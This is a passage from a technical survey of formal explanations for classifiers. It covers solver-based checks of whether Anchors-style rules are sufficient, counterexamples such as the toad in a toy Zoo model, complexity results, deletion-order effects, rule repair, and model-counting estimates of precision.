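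There is usually no single right way to widen a rule, because widening one feature's range can leave less room to widen another's. Suppose a model approves a loan if income and savings add up to at least 60,000, and an applicant has an income of 40,000 and savings of 30,000. The rule could require at least 30,000 of each, or 40,000 in income and 20,000 in savings, or something in between. In each case, neither requirement can fall further. Rocha Filho and colleagues found that widening each feature as far as possible in turn can leave very little room for later features. Their alternative limits how far certain features expand at first. It covered up to 72.60% more instances but took 55.65% more computing time.

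Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2025), in *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles*, choose the widening that covers the largest part of the input space. In their example, a model predicts a high risk of disease for anyone aged 60 or over who weighs 80 kg or more. The instance is a 65-year-old who weighs 85 kg and has blood type A. The model ignores blood type, so the minimal rule is "age 65 and weight 85", and the most general version is "age 60 to 80 and weight 80 to 150". If possible ages run from 20 to 80 and weights from 50 to 150, this version covers a third of the ages and 70% of the weights, or about 23% of the input space.

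Izza and colleagues compared this with ordinary widening on random forests (collections of decision trees that vote) for 12 datasets, with 25 instances from each. Average coverage rose from 5.30% to 18.44% of the input space on a dataset about appendicitis, but only from 9.65% to 9.85% on the iris data. These percentages count every part of the input space equally, whether or not real cases occur there. They also define a version that uses the share of training records within each range. But it multiplies those shares across features, which treats features such as age and weight as independent, so the result isn't the share of records that satisfy the whole rule.

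## Testing whether a rule fails: the search for a counterexample

The toy Zoo model has only seven questions, so a person can work out by hand which animals it classifies as reptiles. For a model with hundreds of splits, which needs another kind of test, Ignatiev and colleagues search for one input that satisfies the rule but gets a different prediction, rather than trying to confirm the prediction for every input that satisfies the rule. If such an input exists, the rule is optimistic. If a complete search finds none, the rule is sufficient.

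### One call to a solver

A rule on the features *S* fails exactly when

$$\exists z:\ \Big[\bigwedge_{i \in S} z_i = x_i\Big] \wedge f(z) \neq f(x),$$

which is the definition of sufficiency negated. The test has four steps:

1. Write the classifier as a set of constraints that link feature values to scores.
2. Add the rule's conditions, which fix some of the features and leave the others free.
3. Add the requirement that the prediction differ from the instance's.
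4. Run a solver to find out whether all of this can hold at once.

If the constraints contradict one another, no input breaks the rule, which proves that the rule is sufficient. Otherwise, the solver returns a value for every variable, and the feature values form a counterexample. This test is Algorithm 2 of the 2019 paper and takes one call to the solver.

Ignatiev and colleagues built the test into a program called XPlainer, which uses the solver Z3. Solvers like Z3 try values for the yes/no variables, work out what follows, and check whether the sums and inequalities can still hold. When they reach a contradiction, they record which choices caused it and skip every other assignment that contains those choices, so one contradiction can rule out an enormous number of inputs. Ignatiev points out that such solvers can also write their proof for another program to check.

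### Boosted trees as constraints

The encoding has a Boolean (true or false) variable for each split in the trees. It has an implication for each path from the top of a tree to a score, and a sum for each class. These are the constraints for the amphibian and reptile trees, with ¬ for "not":

$$(\text{tail} \rightarrow r_1 = -0.0547) \wedge (\neg\text{tail} \rightarrow r_1 = 0.0079) \wedge (v_1 = r_1)$$

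$$(\text{venom} \rightarrow r_7 = 0.0290) \wedge (\neg\text{venom} \rightarrow r_7 = -0.0445) \wedge (v_7 = r_7)$$

Here *r* is the score from one tree and *v* is the total for one class. The two are equal only because each class in the toy model has a single tree. With 50 trees per class, *v* would be the sum of 50 scores.

In a deeper tree, a path has several conditions. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* gives the example of a tree that splits on age and income, where one of the four paths becomes

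$$\text{Age} \geq 30 \wedge \text{Income} \geq 50\text{k} \rightarrow o_1 = -1,$$

with *o*₁ for the tree's output. If an encoding has a separate Boolean for each threshold, it must also tie those Booleans to the underlying number. Otherwise the solver could make the same person younger than 25 and older than 30. A feature with several categories becomes one Boolean per category, plus a constraint that exactly one of them is true.

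The last part is the prediction. The model predicts reptile if *v*₇ is greater than each of the other six totals, so it predicts another class only if *v*₇ ≤ *vᵢ* for at least one other class *i*.

### How the toad comes out

The Anchors rule for the pit viper was "no hair, no milk, not toothed, no fins". Hair and teeth appear in none of the constraints, so those two conditions have no effect. The other two conditions fix the mammal score at −0.0537 and the fish score at −0.0550. Both are always below the reptile score, which is at least −0.0445, so a counterexample needs an amphibian, bird, bug or invertebrate score at least as high as the reptile score.

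The two trees above show that amphibian can outscore reptile only if the animal has no tail and no venom. A tail makes the amphibian score too low, and venom makes the reptile score too high. With neither, amphibian scores 0.0079 and reptile scores −0.0445.

The toad in the Zoo dataset fits this description. It has no hair, milk or fins, and the dataset records it as not toothed, so it satisfies all four conditions of the rule. It also has no tail or venom, and its backbone, four legs and lack of feathers keep the bird, bug and invertebrate scores at −0.0547 or lower. The model classifies it as an amphibian.

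A solver may return any input that meets the constraints, so it could just as well have produced a pit viper with feathers, which the model classifies as a bird. The toad is more convincing because it is a recorded animal. To find more counterexamples, a tester adds a constraint that excludes the one already found and runs the solver again. Ignatiev and colleagues suggest doing this to learn when and why a rule fails, and Ignatiev later mentioned many examples similar to the toad.

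The rule fails for the toad because it includes neither tail nor venom. The toad differs from the pit viper in its name, legs, tail and venom and in not being a predator, but only the differences in tail and venom affect the outcome (the model treats four legs and no legs alike). A sufficient rule for the pit viper must therefore include at least one of the two. Marques-Silva describes a general relationship in which every sufficient rule must include at least one feature from each contrastive explanation, a minimal set of features whose values can be changed to get a different prediction. For the pit viper, feathers, milk, backbone, fins and legs each form such a set alone, and tail and venom form one together. Taking one feature from each set gives exactly the two minimal rules found earlier.

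The same query can also find the model's lowest confidence among all inputs that satisfy a rule. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* does this by replacing the "different prediction" requirement with one on confidence. For boosted trees with two classes, ordinary minimal rules often covered inputs on which the model was much less confident than on the instance being explained.

### Why sampling can't prove a rule

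Anchors tests its candidates on random inputs that satisfy them. If one of those inputs gets a different prediction, the rule is not sufficient, and the sample shows this as conclusively as a solver would. But a sample without any violation proves very little. Suppose 0.1% of the inputs that satisfy a rule get another prediction. The probability that 1,000 independent draws miss all of them is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

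If one input in a thousand is an exception to the rule, it takes 2,995 random draws to bring the probability of missing every exception down to 5%. If only one input in a billion is an exception, it takes about three billion draws.

Even these numbers hold only if the draws come evenly from everything the rule covers. If the sampling method never generates the exceptions, as can happen with Anchors on tabular data, a larger sample won't contain them either.

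Trying every input that satisfies a rule would prove whether the rule ever fails, and this is feasible for the toy model. The Anchors rule fixes the answers for milk and fins, which leaves five yes/no questions and 32 combinations to try. With 50 open questions, there would be about 10¹⁵ combinations.

Sampling works on any classifier, including one available only as an online service, whereas a solver needs the model's internals. Sampling also estimates how often the rule fails, while a single call to a solver can show that exceptions exist but not how common they are.

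### How hard the check is

Checking a rule against a single decision tree is fast. Each leaf, the end point of a path, has a class and the conditions that lead to it. A tester searches the leaves with a different class for one whose conditions don't contradict the rule. Any input that satisfies both the rule and those conditions is a counterexample. A linear model with two classes is just as easy to check. The tester sets each feature the rule leaves free to the end of its range that counts most against the prediction, then sees whether the prediction changes.

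In an ensemble, the trees decide the outcome together, so a counterexample needs a leaf from every tree, with compatible conditions and scores that add up to a different class. Fifty trees of depth 3 have up to 8⁵⁰ combinations of leaves, or about 1.4 × 10⁴⁵. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021) proved that checking a rule for counterexamples is coNP-complete for random forests, and *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) reports the same for neural networks with several layers. Running the classifier on a counterexample confirms it quickly, but no known method is fast in every case at finding one or ruling one out. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no such method exists.

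*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) shows that the check stays coNP-complete even when every tree has a constant size. The number of trees matters more. With *m* trees of *L* leaves each, there are at most *Lᵐ* combinations of leaves to try, which is manageable for two or three trees even if they are large. Bassan and colleagues also found that a single linear model is easy to check, but an ensemble of just two is already hard.

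A rule is minimal if it has no counterexample but removing any single condition would introduce one. Deciding whether a rule meets both requirements is DP-complete for random forests, according to *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* (2021). DP is the class of problems that combine checking that one thing does not exist with checking that another does.

Relaxing the standard a rule must meet can make a minimal rule harder to find. Finding a minimal sufficient rule for a single decision tree takes polynomial time. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) note in their review of earlier results that the problem becomes NP-hard if the rule only has to hold with a certain probability. This is because precision, unlike sufficiency, isn't monotonic.

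### How long it takes in practice

These results describe the worst case, and trained models are often much easier to check. Ignatiev and colleagues checked rules for boosted trees with 50 trees per class, each of depth 3. More or deeper trees hardly improved accuracy on these datasets. The table gives the average time per instance in seconds.

| Dataset | Features | Computing the Anchors rule | Checking a rule |
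|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 12 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Lending Club | 9 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Recidivism | 15 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| COMPAS | 11 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| German credit | 21 | 0.39 | 1.33 |

On four of the five datasets, the check took less time than Anchors took to produce the rule, but on the German credit data it took more than three times as long. That dataset has the most features, and the Anchors rules for it fixed only 2.2 of the 21 on average, so the solver had many combinations of the other features' values to search.

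More recent work on trees doesn't necessarily use much larger models. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) used models of the Adult data with 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6. Its program counts the inputs that satisfy a related condition, which is harder than finding one, so these sizes are only an indirect guide to how large an ensemble a sufficiency check could handle.

Neural networks are much harder to test. In the most common kind, a neuron outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Rocha Filho and colleagues encode this with a binary variable for each neuron that records which case applies. Fixing all these variables leaves only linear constraints, but 100 neurons can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns of values. In 2023, Marques-Silva still listed neural networks among the models for which scale was a problem, while random forests and boosted trees had practical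 solutions.

The networks in recent tests are small by current standards. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) compared its method with VeriX, a tool that computes minimal sufficient rules, on images of handwritten digits. The network had two hidden layers of 50 neurons, a size chosen to reduce time-outs. With 200 neurons per layer, VeriX failed on most image tasks but did well on medical datasets, according to *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026). VeriX has to run a separate check for each feature, and an image has hundreds of pixels, so its failures don't show that a single check of a given rule would be impossible.

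The search can handle much larger networks if the free features may change only a little. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) explained the classification of a digit by a network with about 230,000 neurons of this kind, but no pixel could change by more than 0.25. If black is 0 and white is 1, as is usual for these images, a black pixel could become dark grey but not white. A rule that passes this test holds near the instance but may still be optimistic over the whole input space.

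De Palma and colleagues also deal with a third possible outcome, in which the solver runs out of time. In their small example, a network with nine input features, the standard procedure timed out on two features and kept both in the explanation, although both might have been irrelevant. They label such features "unknown" instead. A tester checking a complete rule needs the same label, since a time-out shows neither that the rule is sufficient nor that it fails.

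### When the check itself is wrong

A solver's proof is about the constraints, so it applies to the classifier only if the two agree on every input. Ties between classes are one place where they may not. In the 2019 encoding, reptile has to score strictly higher than every other class, so an input on which reptile ties for first place counts as a counterexample. Rocha Filho and colleagues do the same for neural networks. The actual software has to choose one of the tied classes, and it may choose the original one, in which case the rule gets the label "optimistic" because of an input that doesn't break it. The opposite mistake is worse. If the encoding requires another class to score strictly higher, it misses any tie that the software resolves against the original prediction, and the rule may look sufficient when it isn't. With two classes the convention is easy to copy exactly. In *Beyond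 Explaining Predictions*, a total of exactly 0 belongs to the positive class, and the constraints follow this. (PyXAI, the library of explanation tools, turned out to have a tie-breaking bug.)

Ties between class scores are more common than one might expect. In the toy Zoo model, the amphibian score for an animal with a tail and the bird score for an animal without feathers are both exactly −0.0547288768. This tie doesn't affect the predicted class, because the mammal score is always at least −0.0537, which is higher.

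Rounding can create ties that the model doesn't have. An animal without fins has a fish score of −0.05498, and one with a backbone has an invertebrate score of −0.05503, but to four decimals both are −0.0550. No prediction in the toy model depends on this difference, but in a model with hundreds of trees, small rounding errors could add up enough to change a close result.

Exact arithmetic doesn't remove the problem, because prediction software normally uses floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216. Subtracting 16,777,216 then leaves 0, whereas subtracting first and then adding 1 leaves 1. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) therefore argues that a checker must use the same precision and order of calculation as the software it checks. Its tool adds up the outputs of all the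 trees and then divides by the number of trees, as the libraries it supports do. Another library might divide each output first, which could change the last digits of the result.

An encoding can also omit the starting value that a boosted-tree model adds to the sum of its trees. In a two-class model, the omission shifts every total, so some inputs with totals near zero change class.

The tester can catch some encoding errors by running the original classifier on each counterexample. If the prediction hasn't changed, the encoding is wrong. This check isn't possible when the solver finds no counterexample. Checking the solver's proof would confirm that the constraints contradict one another, but not that they describe the classifier accurately.

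## Finding irrelevant conditions and repairing rules that fail

A rule that passes a sufficiency check may still contain conditions it doesn't need, and a rule that fails needs other conditions. Ignatiev and colleagues handle both cases by repeating the same check on slightly different rules.

### Deleting one condition at a time

Their Algorithm 1 has to start from a sufficient set of conditions. The instance's complete list of feature values always qualifies. The algorithm then takes the conditions in some order and does the following with each:

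1. Remove the condition.
2. Check whether the remaining conditions are sufficient.
3. If they are, leave the condition out for good. If not, put it back.

Once the algorithm has tested the last condition, the rule is minimal, and a second pass would change nothing. Huang and colleagues prove that if a sufficient rule is no longer sufficient without a certain condition, every minimal sufficient rule contained in it includes that condition. So once the algorithm has put a condition back, no later deletion can make it unnecessary.

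For the pit viper, ten of the 17 features appear in none of the model's trees, so the algorithm can drop them without a check. Suppose it tests venom first among the other seven. The model classifies any animal that meets the other six conditions, including the tail, as a reptile with or without venom, so the algorithm drops venom. It tests the tail next. With both features free, the solver finds an animal that has neither and that the model classifies as an amphibian, so the algorithm restores the tail condition. The other five conditions also have to stay, because each rules out another class. The result is the minimal rule that includes the tail.

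Now suppose the algorithm tests the tail first. A venomous animal that meets the other five conditions is a reptile even without a tail, so the algorithm removes the tail condition. It then has to keep the venom condition, which gives the other minimal rule. It makes no difference when the algorithm tests the other five conditions.

So when the algorithm deletes a condition as irrelevant, this only means that the rule works without it given the other conditions still in the rule. For example, venom is irrelevant if the rule includes the tail, and vice versa. Hair and teeth are irrelevant in the stricter sense that Huang and colleagues use, because no minimal rule for the pit viper includes them. A single run of the algorithm can't show which kind of irrelevance a deleted condition has.

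Conditions that each pass a separate test against the complete instance therefore can't always be deleted together. Tail and venom would both pass, but without both of them the rule would also cover legless animals that have neither, which the model classifies as amphibians. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) describe such features as "individually irrelevant yet jointly critical". A program can still run these tests in parallel and safely keep every condition that fails, because a condition that can't be removed from the complete instance is in every minimal rule.

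### How much the order matters

The effect of deletion order is easy to see in images. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, trained small neural networks to distinguish two handwritten digits, such as 1 and 3. They deleted pixels in order from the top left corner to the bottom right. The rules kept the bottom part of the image, because the top pixels had already been deleted and the remaining ones were needed to rule out the other digit. They acknowledged that these rules are logically correct but give a user no reasonable hint of why the network chose that digit. Starting with the pixels far from the centre, or with the dark ones, gave different minimal rules for the same images.

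Some predictions have many minimal rules. *From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) listed all of them for boosted trees with 50 trees per class and depth 3, the same size as in the 2019 tests. The average instance had 1.8 minimal rules on the Lending Club data, 2.5 on COMPAS, 9.4 on Adult, 16.4 on recidivism and 59.2 on German credit. A single minimal rule for a German borrower is therefore typically one of dozens, and which one is returned depends on the deletion order.

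The order also affects the rule's length. For the first ten images in a standard test set of digits, *VeriX* (2022) compared 100 random orders with one based on how strongly each pixel influences the network. The order based on influence almost always gave a shorter rule, often much shorter. Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) improved on it in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They calculated how far the network's confidence could fall if each pixel alone changed by the permitted amount, and first deleted the pixels that could reduce it least. On images of traffic signs, their rules were up to 38% shorter.

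Further improvements seem to be smaller. De Palma and colleagues compared several orders on traffic signs and photographs of objects. The original VeriX order gave clearly longer rules, but the others gave rules of fairly similar length, and the best order's rules were at most 9% shorter than those from Wu and colleagues' order. Boumazouza and colleagues also point out that choosing a good order is circular, because it requires knowing which features matter, which the explanation is supposed to reveal.

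### Refining a rule that holds

To refine a sufficient rule, XPlainer runs Algorithm 1 on the rule's conditions instead of on the whole instance. Suppose someone uses the rule "hair, milk and a backbone" to explain why the model classifies a bear as a mammal. The algorithm removes hair, because milk alone guarantees the prediction, then keeps milk and removes the backbone. These three checks show that the rule was pessimistic and reduce it to "milk". If the algorithm had kept every condition, the rule would have been realistic.

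Refinement can only remove conditions from the rule it starts with. The lender's model from earlier approves applicants who either own a house or have a steady job, no debts and ten years at the same address. An applicant who meets all four conditions and is 40 years old might receive the rule "steady job, no debts, ten years at the same address, aged 40". Refinement removes the age, leaving three conditions. "Owns a house" would be sufficient by itself, but refinement can't find it because it isn't in the original rule. XPlainer can also look for the smallest sufficient rule instead of any minimal one, but in refinement it searches only the original rule's conditions, so it would give the same answer here.

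### Repairing a rule that fails

Repairing an optimistic rule requires adding at least one condition, because a rule that fails still fails with fewer conditions. Algorithm 3 therefore starts from the complete instance and deletes conditions, testing those outside the failed rule first and the rule's own conditions last. This order tends to keep the original rule's conditions, since a condition is harder to delete when few others remain that could make it redundant.

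The Anchors rule for the pit viper was "no hair, no milk, not toothed, no fins", which leaves 13 conditions outside it. Suppose the algorithm tests them in the order in which the dataset lists them:

- The name goes, and so do the conditions on eggs, flying, living in water, hunting, breathing, being domestic and being cat-sized. The model uses none of them.
- "No feathers", "backbone" and "legs = 0" stay.
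- "Venomous" comes before "tail" in the dataset, so it goes and the tail stays.

The algorithm then goes through the four conditions of the Anchors rule, removing "no hair" and "not toothed" and keeping "no milk" and "no fins". The result is "no feathers, no milk, backbone, no fins, legs = 0, tail", the same repair that Ignatiev and colleagues report.

They note that the algorithm doesn't guarantee the repair with the fewest changes. For the pit viper, no other minimal rule is closer. The published repair adds four conditions and removes two, and so would the only other minimal rule, the one with venom. (Adding the four and removing nothing would be a smaller change, but the rule would then be pessimistic.)

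The algorithm can miss a closer repair, as an example from the lender's model shows. Suppose the failed rule is "steady job and no debts". Adding "ten years at the same address" would repair it with one change. But if the algorithm tests the ten years first, it deletes them, because owning a house is still in the list and is enough for approval. It then has to keep the house, which makes the conditions about the job and debts unnecessary. The resulting rule is "owns a house", which is three changes away from the original and keeps none of its conditions. If the algorithm had tested the house first, it would have found the closer repair.

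Reliably finding the closest repair is probably much harder. Ignatiev and colleagues compare it to diagnosing a faulty system with as few changes as possible, which in several settings remains hard even if every solver call is instant. Their algorithm avoids this difficulty by making one call per feature and accepting whichever repair it reaches.

### The sets behind both tasks

Refinement and repair are closely related, because the same collection of feature sets determines which conditions a rule lacks and which it can lose. These sets are the contrastive explanations mentioned earlier, the minimal sets of features whose change can alter the prediction. In symbols, *Y* is such a set if

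$$\exists z:\ \Big[\bigwedge_{i \notin Y} z_i = x_i\Big] \wedge f(z) \neq f(x)$$

and no smaller set inside *Y* has this property. A contrastive set answers the question "Why not another class?", whereas a minimal sufficient rule answers "Why this class?"

A rule is sufficient exactly when it includes at least one feature from every contrastive set. As noted earlier, every sufficient rule must do this. Conversely, if a rule fails, its counterexample differs from the instance only in features the rule leaves free, and some or all of those differing features form a contrastive set with no feature in the rule. A set that contains at least one element from each of several other sets is called a hitting set, so the minimal sufficient rules are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations. Ignatiev and colleagues proved in 2020 that each contrastive explanation is, in turn, a minimal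 hitting set of the minimal sufficient rules, building on Reiter's work from the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems. In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) showed that the relationship still holds when background constraints exclude some inputs.

The pit viper has six contrastive sets:

| Features to change | New prediction | Condition in the Anchors rule |
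|---|---|---|
| Feathers | Bird | None |
| Milk | Mammal | No milk |
| Fins | Fish | No fins |
| Backbone | Invertebrate | None |
| Legs | Bug | None |
| Tail and venomous | Amphibian | None |

The Anchors rule has no condition from four of the six contrastive sets. Since no two sets share a feature, any repair has to add at least four conditions. Hair and teeth are in none of the sets, so no sufficient rule needs them. A condition can be removed from a sufficient rule if every contrastive set it belongs to contains another of the rule's conditions. When the tail and venom are both in the rule, either can therefore be removed, but the other must stay because it is then the only condition from their set.

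### From counterexamples to a smallest rule

Nobody has to know all the contrastive sets in advance to find a smallest sufficient rule. The 2018 paper has an algorithm that collects what it needs from counterexamples, adapted from a method for logical formulas that Ignatiev, Morgado and Marques-Silva (2016), in *Propositional Abduction with Implicit Hitting Sets*, had improved. It starts with an empty collection and repeats these steps:

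1. Find the shortest rule that includes a feature from every set collected so far.
2. Check whether the rule is sufficient. If it is, stop.
3. If it isn't, take the counterexample, note which features differ from the instance, and add them to the collection as a new set.

The algorithm starts with the empty rule. For the pit viper, the first counterexample might be an animal that differs only in having no tail and no venom, which gives the set "tail, venomous". The algorithm then tries, say, "tail" alone. A pit viper with feathers breaks that rule and adds the set "feathers". Four more counterexamples could add milk, fins, backbone and legs, and the seventh check then confirms a rule with six conditions. This is the best case. The algorithm may take more rounds if the solver returns an animal that differs from the pit viper in many ways at once, because that does less to narrow down which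 conditions the rule needs.

When the algorithm stops, the rule is as short as possible, because every sufficient rule must include a feature from each collected set, and no shorter rule does.

In the lender example, this method finds the short rule that refinement missed. The first counterexample might be an applicant without a house or a steady job. If the algorithm then tries "steady job", it may find someone who has a job but also has debts and no house. Owning a house is the only condition both applicants fail, so the next rule is "owns a house", which passes.

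### What each task costs

Finding a minimal rule takes at most one solver call per feature, so the number of calls grows linearly with the size of the input, as *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) notes. A 28-by-28-pixel digit image may need 784 calls, and each call can be slow for neural networks.

Wu and colleagues reduce the number of checks by testing a batch of consecutive features together and splitting the batch only if the check fails. This produces the same rule as testing one feature at a time. It saves many checks when long runs of pixels are irrelevant, but it can take extra checks when most features have to stay (five instead of four when all four features are needed). Together with a better order for comparing the classes, batching cut the time on digit images by up to 90%. They also tried QuickXplain, an older divide-and-conquer method, which tends to give shorter rules but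 takes longer.

A smallest rule is harder to find because the question contains one search inside another: is there a short rule such that no input breaks it? In the worst case, the number of solver calls grows exponentially with the number of features. These are the average times in seconds for boosted trees in the 2019 tests:

| Dataset | Repair, minimal | Repair, smallest | Refinement, minimal | Refinement, smallest |
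|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.41 | 1.58 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Lending Club | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Recidivism | 0.29 | 1.18 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| COMPAS | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| German credit | 8.26 | 63.02 | 1.89 | 7.14 |

On four datasets, computing even a smallest rule took less than two seconds. On the German credit data, repair took 8.26 seconds for a minimal rule and 63.02 for a smallest one, which was 2.7 conditions shorter on average. But Ignatiev and colleagues say in a footnote that smallest-rule repair computes a rule from scratch, so unlike minimal-rule repair, it isn't designed to preserve the rule that failed. If the refinement times for the German data are for Anchors rules, they are averages over very few cases, because only about three of the 1,000 Anchors rules for that dataset were sufficient.

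The extra time sometimes makes rules only slightly shorter. In the 2018 experiments on neural networks with 10 to 20 hidden neurons, the smallest rules for a dataset on glass had 7.68 conditions on average, and minimal rules had 7.82. The difference was larger for hepatitis patients, with 9.39 conditions against 11.42, but the average time rose from 0.06 to 2.89 seconds. On three of the twelve datasets, the program couldn't find smallest rules for every instance within half an hour, and on digit images it didn't find one within an hour. Ignatiev and colleagues concluded that the overall advantage of smallest rules "seems questionable". That seems fair for the glass data, but less so for German credit.

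Listing every minimal rule is sometimes a practical alternative. The 2020 program looks for a minimal hitting set of the contrastive sets it has found so far, skipping any that contain a known rule. If the candidate is sufficient, it is a new minimal rule. Otherwise the program reduces the counterexample to a new contrastive set, and it continues until no candidates remain. This took an average of 16.9 seconds per German borrower and at most 193 seconds. The shortest rule on a complete list is a smallest sufficient rule, and the one with the fewest differences from a failed rule is its closest minimal repair, so one list would solve both of the harder problems. Comparing the 16.9 seconds with the 63.02 seconds suggests that the slower time partly reflects the method, but the two figures come from separate experiments and may not be directly comparable. The approach is practical only if the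 list is short. If a classifier outputs yes whenever at least 10 of 21 features are present, an instance with all 21 has 352,716 minimal rules, each with 10 conditions.

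## Measuring how badly a rule fails and how much it over-specifies

The labels have no degrees, so a rule with one exception among a million inputs is as "optimistic" as one that is wrong for most of the inputs it covers. Someone deciding whether to rely on a rule needs to count how often it fails, and someone choosing between two rules that never fail may want to count how many inputs each leaves out.

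### Exact precision

If every input counts equally, a rule's precision is a ratio of two counts:

$$\mathrm{prec}(S) = \frac{\big|\{z : z_S = x_S \ \text{and}\ f(z) = f(x)\}\big|}{\big|\{z : z_S = x_S\}\big|},$$

where *z*_S = *x*_S means that *z* has the instance's value for every feature in *S*. A rule is sufficient exactly when this ratio is 1. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) calls the task of computing it Count-Completions, because each input in the denominator completes the rule by filling in the features it leaves free.

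The Anchors rule for the pit viper (no hair, no milk, not toothed, no fins) leaves open five of the questions that the Zoo model asks: feathers, backbone, six legs, tail and venom. These have 32 possible combinations of answers. The model predicts a reptile only if the animal has no feathers, has a backbone, does not have six legs, and has a tail or venom. Three combinations meet these conditions, so the rule's precision is 3/32, or 9.4%. This is still higher than the empty rule's precision of 3/128, or 2.3%.

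But this calculation treats "six legs" as a yes/no feature, so half of all possible animals have six legs. The dataset records six different numbers of legs (0, 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8). If each is equally likely, five animals in six pass the test on legs instead of one in two, and the precision rises to 15.6%. Both answers are correct, even though the rule and the model are the same in both calculations. A list of real animals would give a third answer. It would depend heavily on how many birds were listed, because ordinary birds satisfy all four conditions.

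Adding the missing conditions one at a time shows how much the label "optimistic" conceals:

| Rule | Precision, "six legs" as yes/no | Precision, six equally likely leg counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors rule | 9.4% | 15.6% |
| … and no feathers | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| … and a backbone | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| … and not six legs | 75% | 75% |
| … and a tail | 100% | 100% |

The first four rules are all optimistic, although the fourth is right eight times as often as the first in the yes/no version.

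Sampling is a good way to estimate a rule's precision, though it can't prove that the precision is exactly 100%. With 10,000 independent draws, the standard error is at most half a percentage point, which is easily small enough to distinguish 67% from 99%. Sampling works less well if the inputs must also meet a constraint that random draws rarely satisfy. In that case, a program can count solutions to a logical formula instead.

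### Checking Anchors' own estimates

Anchors reports an estimated precision with each rule. Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, tested these estimates by writing the classifier, the rule and a description of the allowed inputs as one formula. They counted the inputs that satisfy the formula and calculated the fraction of them that get the original prediction.

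Their classifiers were binarized neural networks, in which every weight and every internal neuron's output is either −1 or 1. An internal neuron's output depends only on whether a sum of whole numbers reaches a threshold. Rounding the threshold up to a whole number therefore doesn't change the output, and the formula matches the network without the rounding problems that affect boosted trees. The networks had about 25 neurons per layer. They were right 82% of the time on the Adult income data, 83% on Lending Club loans and 63% on recidivism, about the same as boosted trees. Even these small networks needed formulas with 21,000 to 75,000 variables.

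Exact counting wasn't feasible at this size, so they used an approximate counter, ApproxMC3. It adds random constraints that divide the solutions into many groups of roughly equal size, counts one group and multiplies by the number of groups. They ran Anchors with its usual threshold of 0.95 on 300 random test inputs from each dataset. These are the average precisions, as Ignatiev later tabulated them:

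| Dataset | Anchors' estimate | Counted, all inputs | Counted, near the instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Lending Club | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Recidivism | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

According to Anchors, about one covered input in a hundred should get a different prediction. On the Adult data, counting over all inputs gave one in three. (The 2019 paper reports the average gaps instead, as 0.34, 0.13 and 0.25. Ignatiev's text gives 0.25 for Adult, which doesn't fit his own table.)

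The counter's guaranteed accuracy is too weak to support these figures. The settings ensure only that each count has at least an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of the truth. A ratio of two such counts could be wrong by a factor of 3.24, so a measured 0.67 would be compatible with a true precision of 1. In practice the counter is much more accurate. Narodytska and colleagues cite an observed error of about 3.7%, and found a similar error in their own preliminary tests on ratios. If both counts were wrong by that much in opposite directions, a measured 0.67 would still mean a true precision between 0.62 and 0.72. Based on this observed accuracy, the gap on the Adult data is almost certainly real.

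The definition of "near the instance" is also broad. It includes every input that satisfies the rule and differs from the instance in at most half of the features the rule leaves free. With ten free features, an input with five of them changed still counts as near. A stricter definition might have brought the counts closer to Anchors' estimates.

Random sampling error is unlikely to explain average gaps this large, because Anchors accepts a rule only once a lower confidence bound on its precision exceeds the threshold. A more likely reason is that Anchors fills in the free features from recorded data, while the counts weight every combination equally, including ones that may never occur. A reader who sees "precision 0.99" beside a rule cannot tell whether it was measured over recorded data or over all combinations.

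### Rules that may have exceptions

Accepting some exceptions to a rule can be worthwhile, because a rule with none may be far too long. In *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021) note that a rule with one condition can have an error of 1% even when the only rule without errors needs every feature.

For example, suppose a model has 15 binary features, and consider an instance whose first feature is 1. The model predicts 1 for every input whose first feature is 1, except the 14 that differ from this instance in exactly one feature. It predicts 0 for those 14 and for every input whose first feature is 0. The rule "the first feature is 1" covers 16,384 inputs with 14 exceptions, so its precision is 99.9%. But changing any one of the instance's 15 features changes the prediction, so a sufficient rule has to fix all 15 and therefore covers only the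 instance itself.

A probabilistic explanation is a rule whose precision is at least some threshold τ. When τ = 1, it is an ordinary sufficient rule. Anchors also searches for such rules but estimates their precision by sampling, while work on probabilistic explanations usually computes precision from the model itself, assuming all inputs are equally likely.

Adding a condition to a rule with exceptions can lower its precision, as happened with the four-feature classifier earlier. Another example is a model with three yes/no features that gives a positive prediction only for 000, 001, 010, 011 and 111. For the instance 111, the empty rule has a precision of 5/8. Adding "the first feature is 1" leaves 100, 101, 110 and 111. Only 111 is positive, so the precision falls to 1/4.

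As a result, the deletion algorithm may no longer finish in one pass. Let τ be 5/8 in this example and test the conditions in the order second, third, first:

- Without the second condition, the rule covers 101 and 111. Its precision is 1/2, so the condition stays.
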